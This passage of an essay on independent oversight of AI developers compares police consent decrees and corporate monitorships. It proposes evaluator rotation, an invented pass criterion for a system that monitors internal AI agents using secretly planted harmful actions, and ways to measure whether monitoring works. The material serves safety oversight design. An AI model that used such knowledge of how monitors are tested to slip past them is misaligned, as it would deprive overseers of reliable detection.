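Other fields rotate the people who do the oversight while the oversight itself continues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants but normally limits them to seven years at one site. US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, though the audit firm can stay.

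An AI evaluator would need to rotate staff faster, but not all at once. A team of six could replace two members every six months, so that each served for 18 months. At every handover, the four remaining members would have worked there for at least six months, so the newcomers could bring a fresh view without having to learn everything from documents.

Rotating individuals doesn't remove their employer's interest in keeping the contract. Renewable terms address that interest badly if the developer controls renewal, because the developer can punish a critical report each time the contract is up for renewal. Renewable terms are still useful because somebody has to ask at each renewal whether the evaluator is any good, and a newer organisation can compete for the work.

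The best arrangement would probably be for the developer to commit to having an evaluator at all times, with each organisation serving a fixed term of perhaps three years and overlapping with its successor for a few months. An organisation could return after sitting out a term. Someone outside the company's management would choose the successor, since otherwise the developer could wait three years and pick a gentler one. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the term limit might need exceptions for rare skills, but the developer shouldn't grant them.

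#### An illustration of a workable criterion

The following criterion is invented. It covers one subject, the system that monitors a developer's internal AI agents. The evaluator would end intensive testing once the developer had met all these conditions for three quarters in a row:

- The evaluator has traced a random sample of agent activity and found that the system covers at least 99% of it.
- The evaluator has planted 100 simulated harmful actions without warning, and the system has flagged at least 95.
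- Staff have responded to every serious alarm within 24 hours.
- The developer has fixed every serious fault from earlier reports, and the evaluator has tested the repairs.

The evaluator would then make one unannounced check each quarter. Full testing would resume if a check failed, a serious incident occurred, or the developer introduced a much more capable model or rebuilt the monitoring system.

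The test separates good systems from mediocre ones fairly well. A system that really flags 98% of the planted actions would pass that part of the test in three straight quarters about 95% of the time. One that flags 90% would pass all three only about once in 5,000 attempts. These figures assume that the system stays equally good throughout and that the planted actions resemble what a misbehaving agent would actually do. The second assumption is shakier, so the evaluator should continually invent new actions and keep them secret from the developer.

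An evaluator that invents new actions could appear to be changing the standard, so the contract should fix the pass mark and the range of behaviour in advance but leave the particular actions open. The developer could apply for release from monitoring, the evaluator would publish the results, and a body outside management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, would decide. The evaluator's total budget would stay the same whether or not the system passed, so it could report compliance without losing income, and its staff would move on to the next subject.

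## Do monitored organisations change?

A developer could meet every condition in its contract and be no safer if the conditions covered the wrong things. Monitoring can have three kinds of result: the organisation completes paperwork, such as new policies and training records; its people behave differently; and the new behaviour lasts after the monitor leaves. Monitors spend much of their time checking the paperwork, but the public mainly cares about behaviour.

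### Chicago's paperwork

Chicago's police adopted new policies under a consent decree, but their behaviour did not clearly improve. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the policy changes with police behaviour. In August 2019, five months after the decree took effect, the city complied with only about 30% of the paragraphs that the monitor assessed. By June 2022, it had reached at least preliminary compliance with most of the decree, which generally means that the police had adopted suitable policies.

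Over the same period, the number of people the police killed hardly changed. Complaints against officers rose to just over 100 a week, from a low of 80 or 90 before the decree. Officers did report using force less often, an average of 337 times a month compared with 381 before the decree. But the average was 416 in the decree's first year, and the later drop may mean that officers were doing less police work, especially during the pandemic.

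The Manhattan Institute is sceptical of consent decrees, and it judged this one while the reforms were still under way. Police killings had also fallen sharply from about 2015, after protests over the shooting of a teenager, Laquan McDonald, so the easiest improvements may have come before the decree. The figures don't prove that the decree failed, but the compliance scores alone would have suggested that policing was improving quickly.

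### Lawsuits, deaths and crime

*Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017) tried to measure the effect of consent decrees on police behaviour by counting civil rights lawsuits against 23 departments before and after the Justice Department intervened. It found that intervention may be associated with a modest reduction in the risk of being sued. The Bulwark's *Consent Decrees for Police Reform* puts the reduction at 23% to 36%. According to Improving Police's *Federal Consent Decrees Do They Work* (2017), the higher figure is an average maximum, usually reached while the decree is in force. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance adds that the benefit may not last.

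Lawsuits are an indirect measure of misconduct. A resident who trusts a new complaints office may complain there instead of suing, and lawyers may look harder for clients after a scandal. All 23 departments had also attracted federal attention, so they may not resemble departments that never did.

Goh (2020) comes closest to measuring the monitor's effect separately. Goh used a crowd-sourced record of deaths in police encounters to study more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016. The Justice Department had intervened in 36 of them.

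| Federal action | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without one | No significant change |
| Letter recommending reforms that the department could ignore | 85% more |

The monitors may not have caused the fall in killings, because they weren't assigned at random. A decree with a monitor may also have had stricter terms, a more determined judge or a city more willing to pay for reform. The 36 departments also make very small groups once they are divided by type of intervention. A significant fall in one group and no significant change in another doesn't prove that the two differ, because the second group may have too few cases for a fall to be detected. There was little evidence of fewer killings under consent decrees in general.

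The result for the letters is another reason for caution. Goh suggests that departments saw them as a mild reprimand and carried on as before. That could explain why deaths didn't fall, but it is hard to believe that a letter nearly doubled them. More likely, the departments that received letters already differed from the rest, or there were too few of them to give a reliable estimate. The same problems could affect the estimate for monitors.

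Outside scrutiny could also do harm if officers respond by doing less police work. In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer (2020) studied crime in the two years after 27 investigations. They compared each city with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other cities chosen to estimate how much crime the city would have had without an investigation.

In the 22 cities where the investigation did not closely follow a "viral" police killing, homicides fell by about 6 per 100,000 residents over the two years. The other five investigations, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside, followed killings that had caused protests and drawn national attention. Homicides in those cities rose by about 21 per 100,000. Devi and Fryer estimate that these five investigations caused 893 extra homicides and more than 33,000 extra felonies.

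The main explanation proposed for the jump in crime after investigations is that officers did less policing. Chicago's police recorded 1,132 contacts with civilians on the day before the investigation was announced and 359 on a day three weeks later. In Riverside, pedestrian and traffic stops fell by 54% in the following month. Crime didn't jump in cities that had a viral shooting but no investigation, which makes it less likely that the shootings alone caused the increase.

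Five cities is a very small sample, and a killing that brings in federal investigators may differ from one that doesn't. Devi and Fryer acknowledge they can't tell whether future investigations would have the same effect. They also studied investigations rather than monitors. In Chicago, the investigation began in December 2015 and the decree took effect in March 2019, so the two years they measured were over before the monitor started.

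*The Impact of Department of Justice Reform Agreements on Arrest Rates* (Skinner, 2024) used arrests from 1995 to 2018 to compare large cities with and without reform agreements about discrimination. Arrests fell early in the reforms, but racial disparities in arrests did not change consistently. Officers may have arrested fewer people of every race without becoming any fairer.

The most recent evidence is much weaker. In March 2026 PORAC, the police officers' association, compared average violent and property crime rates in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland for three years before and three years after their decrees. Seven of the eight rates had risen. But PORAC had no comparison cities, so the increases may have been unrelated to the decrees. It also complains that nobody has evaluated consent decrees comprehensively in more than 30 years, which seems to be true.

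### Why police departments are hard to compare

The Justice Department usually investigates a police department when something has gone badly wrong, which is often when complaints and lawsuits are unusually high. Some improvement is then likely even if nobody changes anything. If a department's monthly complaints vary by chance between 20 and 40, and investigators arrive after a month with 40, the next month will almost certainly have fewer.

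A new chief, public protests and extra money for training may also coincide with the decree, and any of them could change how officers behave. Reforms can change the measurements too, because if a decree makes it easier to complain, complaints may rise while misconduct falls.

There are also few cases to study. The Manhattan Institute cites a count of 79 federal interventions since 1995, of which only 20 led to consent decrees. Most of those decrees had monitors, so there are hardly any without one to compare them with. None of these studies can fully separate the monitor's effect from the decree's, and none compares monitors who were paid in different ways.

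The Justice Department could run a better test by using a lottery to choose some eligible police departments to investigate and comparing them with the rest. Devi and Fryer report that many more departments meet the basic criteria than the Justice Department investigates. Leaving a violent department without a monitor for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend, but a judge could reasonably try different kinds of monitoring in different cities.

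### After the monitor leaves

*Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) looked at what happened after oversight ended in Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati, and found very different results across the three cities.

Pittsburgh's police got worse again after their decree ended. Residents made an average of 556 allegations of misconduct a year while it was in force, from 1997 to 2002. Over the next six years the average was 822, 48% more, even as the department disciplined fewer officers. Researchers from the Vera Institute of Justice visited about a year after the decree ended and found the main reforms still in place. The Bulwark later cited their findings as evidence that decrees can work, but the visit was too early to show much of the decline.

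Officers used force about 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005, and 1,427 times a year from 2006 to 2012. A change of leadership may have been partly responsible for the increase, as Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried out the reforms, left in January 2006.

The record of Washington's police department was mixed. When oversight ended in 2008, its monitor, Michael Bromwich, who later monitored Apple, said that the reforms were embedded in the department and a model for other cities. Allegations of misconduct rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009. But Chanin found that the city paid out less in lawsuits over the use of force, excluding cases that arose from two large protests.

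Cincinnati's improvements lasted. Officers used force 46% less in 2012 than in 2002. Allegations of excessive force fell by 36% between 2006, the last full year of oversight, and 2012, even though the reforms had made it easier to complain by phone, by email or anonymously. Cincinnati had also signed a separate agreement with community groups and the police union that required broader changes than other cities had to make. That may have given local people more reason to keep the reforms going.

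Cincinnati was also one of the five cities where Devi and Fryer found that crime rose after a viral killing and an investigation. An investigation could therefore be followed by more crime in the short term and better policing in the long term. A study covering only the first two years would have missed the improvement.

Chanin doesn't claim that oversight caused any of these changes. Records from before the reforms were often missing, and only three of the 11 departments that had completed their reforms were willing or able to share their data. Departments with worse results may have been less willing to share theirs. He recommends that monitors set goals for results such as complaints and the use of force, because their assessments had been almost entirely about process.

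### Why so little is known about companies

There is even less evidence on company monitors. Few companies have had one, the monitors' reports are usually confidential, and there is no agreed way to measure success. Bribery can also be harder to detect than police violence, which often has witnesses or is caught on video. A company with no new scandal after its monitorship may therefore have reformed, or it may have become better at hiding misconduct.

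Most of what researchers know about whether monitored organisations change comes from interviews. For *Corporate Monitorships and New Governance Regulation* (2011), Ford and Hess interviewed 20 people by telephone in the summer of 2008. They approached 32 monitors, nine of whom agreed to talk. They also interviewed current and former prosecutors and regulators, compliance consultants and one person who had monitored other kinds of organisation. None of the companies they contacted replied.

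The monitors did very different work, even under almost identical settlement agreements. Some interviewed employees at every level and made surprise visits to branch offices. Others saw no need to talk to anyone below senior management. One refused to consider the company's culture because he didn't think anyone could measure it, although the government had blamed that culture for the company's crimes.

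Most monitors were lawyers, many of them former prosecutors, and the consultants worried that these lawyers would misread what they saw. One lawyer who later became a monitor had said in a published interview that employees rarely using a hotline for reporting wrongdoing was a sign of a healthy culture. The consultants disagreed, and preferred surveys and group discussions. They had a commercial interest in saying that monitors needed their skills, but they were right that employees may stay silent because they expect retaliation or think nothing will change.

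Interviewees also described ways a monitor can help. One compliance officer got reluctant managers to accept changes by having the monitor include the changes in a report. But Ford and Hess had no data on whether monitorships succeeded, and one interviewee said, "Maybe it turned out okay, maybe it didn't, maybe nobody knows". Ford and Hess hypothesised that good results depended more on motivated individuals than on the system.

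Even a monitor's praise can be a poor guide to whether a company has changed. Frederick Lacey became the monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb after an accounting fraud, and in 2007 he praised its "outstanding global compliance program" and reformed culture. His monitorship ended in June. That September the company agreed to pay more than $515 million over illegal drug marketing and pricing, and some of the misconduct had happened while Lacey was there. He may have been right about the accounting, but he had praised the whole company, and prosecutors agreed to the new settlement partly because of what he said about its progress.

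#### The Accountability Office's review

In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Justice Department's settlements with companies. In *Corporate Crime* (2009), its testimony to Congress that November, GAO concluded that prosecutors had followed the rules for selecting monitors but had not made clear their own role in disputes between companies and monitors. Some companies were worried about their monitors' fees or scope of work but didn't know how the department could help, according to Eileen Larence, a GAO director quoted in Compliance Week. GAO recommended that every agreement explain the department's role in these disputes.

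The full report followed in December. According to the summary in NCJRS Virtual Library's *Corporate Crime* (2009), the department had no performance measures for assessing its settlement agreements. It could show that it had chosen monitors properly, but without such measures it could not show that they had done any good.

More than 15 years later, Haugh and Chen made the same complaint on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They want monitors to measure employees' behaviour, introduce a change and then measure it again. This would be a big improvement, though without a comparison group it would share some of the weaknesses of the police studies.

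#### Volkswagen's culture

Volkswagen's monitor had an unusually broad task. For years, the company had used software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Veronica Root Martinez describes how the monitor looked beyond technical compliance to the culture that had made the cheating possible. The work covered the company's governance, how employees reported problems, whether leaders were held accountable, and how open the company was.

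Root Martinez offers no data on whether Volkswagen's culture changed. She writes that the limited research suggests monitorships may reduce violations while the monitor is present, but that the effect often fades afterwards. Pittsburgh's police followed much the same pattern.

Volkswagen's behaviour would be easier to measure than its culture. Independent laboratories could test its cars on the road before, during and after the monitorship. These tests would detect only one kind of cheating, but the results wouldn't depend on what employees told the monitor.

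### How to judge an AI monitor

AI evaluators can measure some results more easily than monitors of police forces or companies can, because they can attack a system and then attack it again after the developer has repaired it. When METR found unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems, for example, the best evidence of improvement would have been a second attack that failed. But many of the figures a developer could publish would be easy to misread.

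| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults found and repaired | Whether systems are getting safer | A new fault may replace each one repaired |
| Time taken to detect and understand an incident | Whether the developer notices trouble sooner | It leaves out incidents that nobody ever detects |
| Share of known incidents disclosed | Whether the developer is open about failures | The developer may define "incident" narrowly |
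| Recommendations adopted | Whether the developer listens | Easy recommendations raise the score |
| Policies written and staff trained | Whether the paperwork is complete | Staff may ignore the policies |
| Concerns that staff raise with evaluators | What worries the people closest to the work | Silence may mean fear |

The number of reported incidents is especially misleading. Suppose a developer has 20 serious incidents in a year and detects a quarter of them, so it reports five. The next year it has only 12 but detects three-quarters, so it reports nine. The number of reported incidents has almost doubled, though the developer has become safer and better at detecting incidents.

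An evaluator could correct for this with planted tests, like those in the earlier criterion for ending intensive monitoring. If the developer catches 75% of the tests and detects nine real incidents, about 12 probably occurred, provided that real incidents are about as hard to spot as the tests.

A developer could also respond to scrutiny by doing less, as Chicago's officers seem to have done. If every failed safety test might end up in a public report, managers may run fewer tests, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts. The developer should therefore publish how many tests it ran, how demanding they were, and how many its models failed.

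#### Testing the monitor's own effect

Too few companies lead AI development for a useful comparison between those with evaluators and those without, but an evaluator could run an experiment inside one company. Suppose 20 teams there use AI agents, and each team has its own safeguards. The evaluator plants test incidents in all 20 teams, then picks ten at random to examine closely. Six months later, it plants new incidents in all 20.

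If the share of incidents caught rises from 60% to 85% in the examined teams and from 60% to 70% in the others, the best estimate is that close examination added 15 percentage points. The remaining 10 points probably had other causes, such as better software. Teams talk to one another, so the other teams might copy some of the repairs, and the experiment would then understate the evaluator's effect. With only 20 teams, the evaluator would also need to repeat the experiment before relying heavily on the result.

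To find out whether the improvement lasts, the evaluator could stop examining the ten teams and plant more incidents a year later. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are too short for this, so the contracts would have to let an evaluator return. The evaluator should also test again whenever the person in charge of the safeguards leaves, since Pittsburgh's police used force much more often after their reforming chief left.
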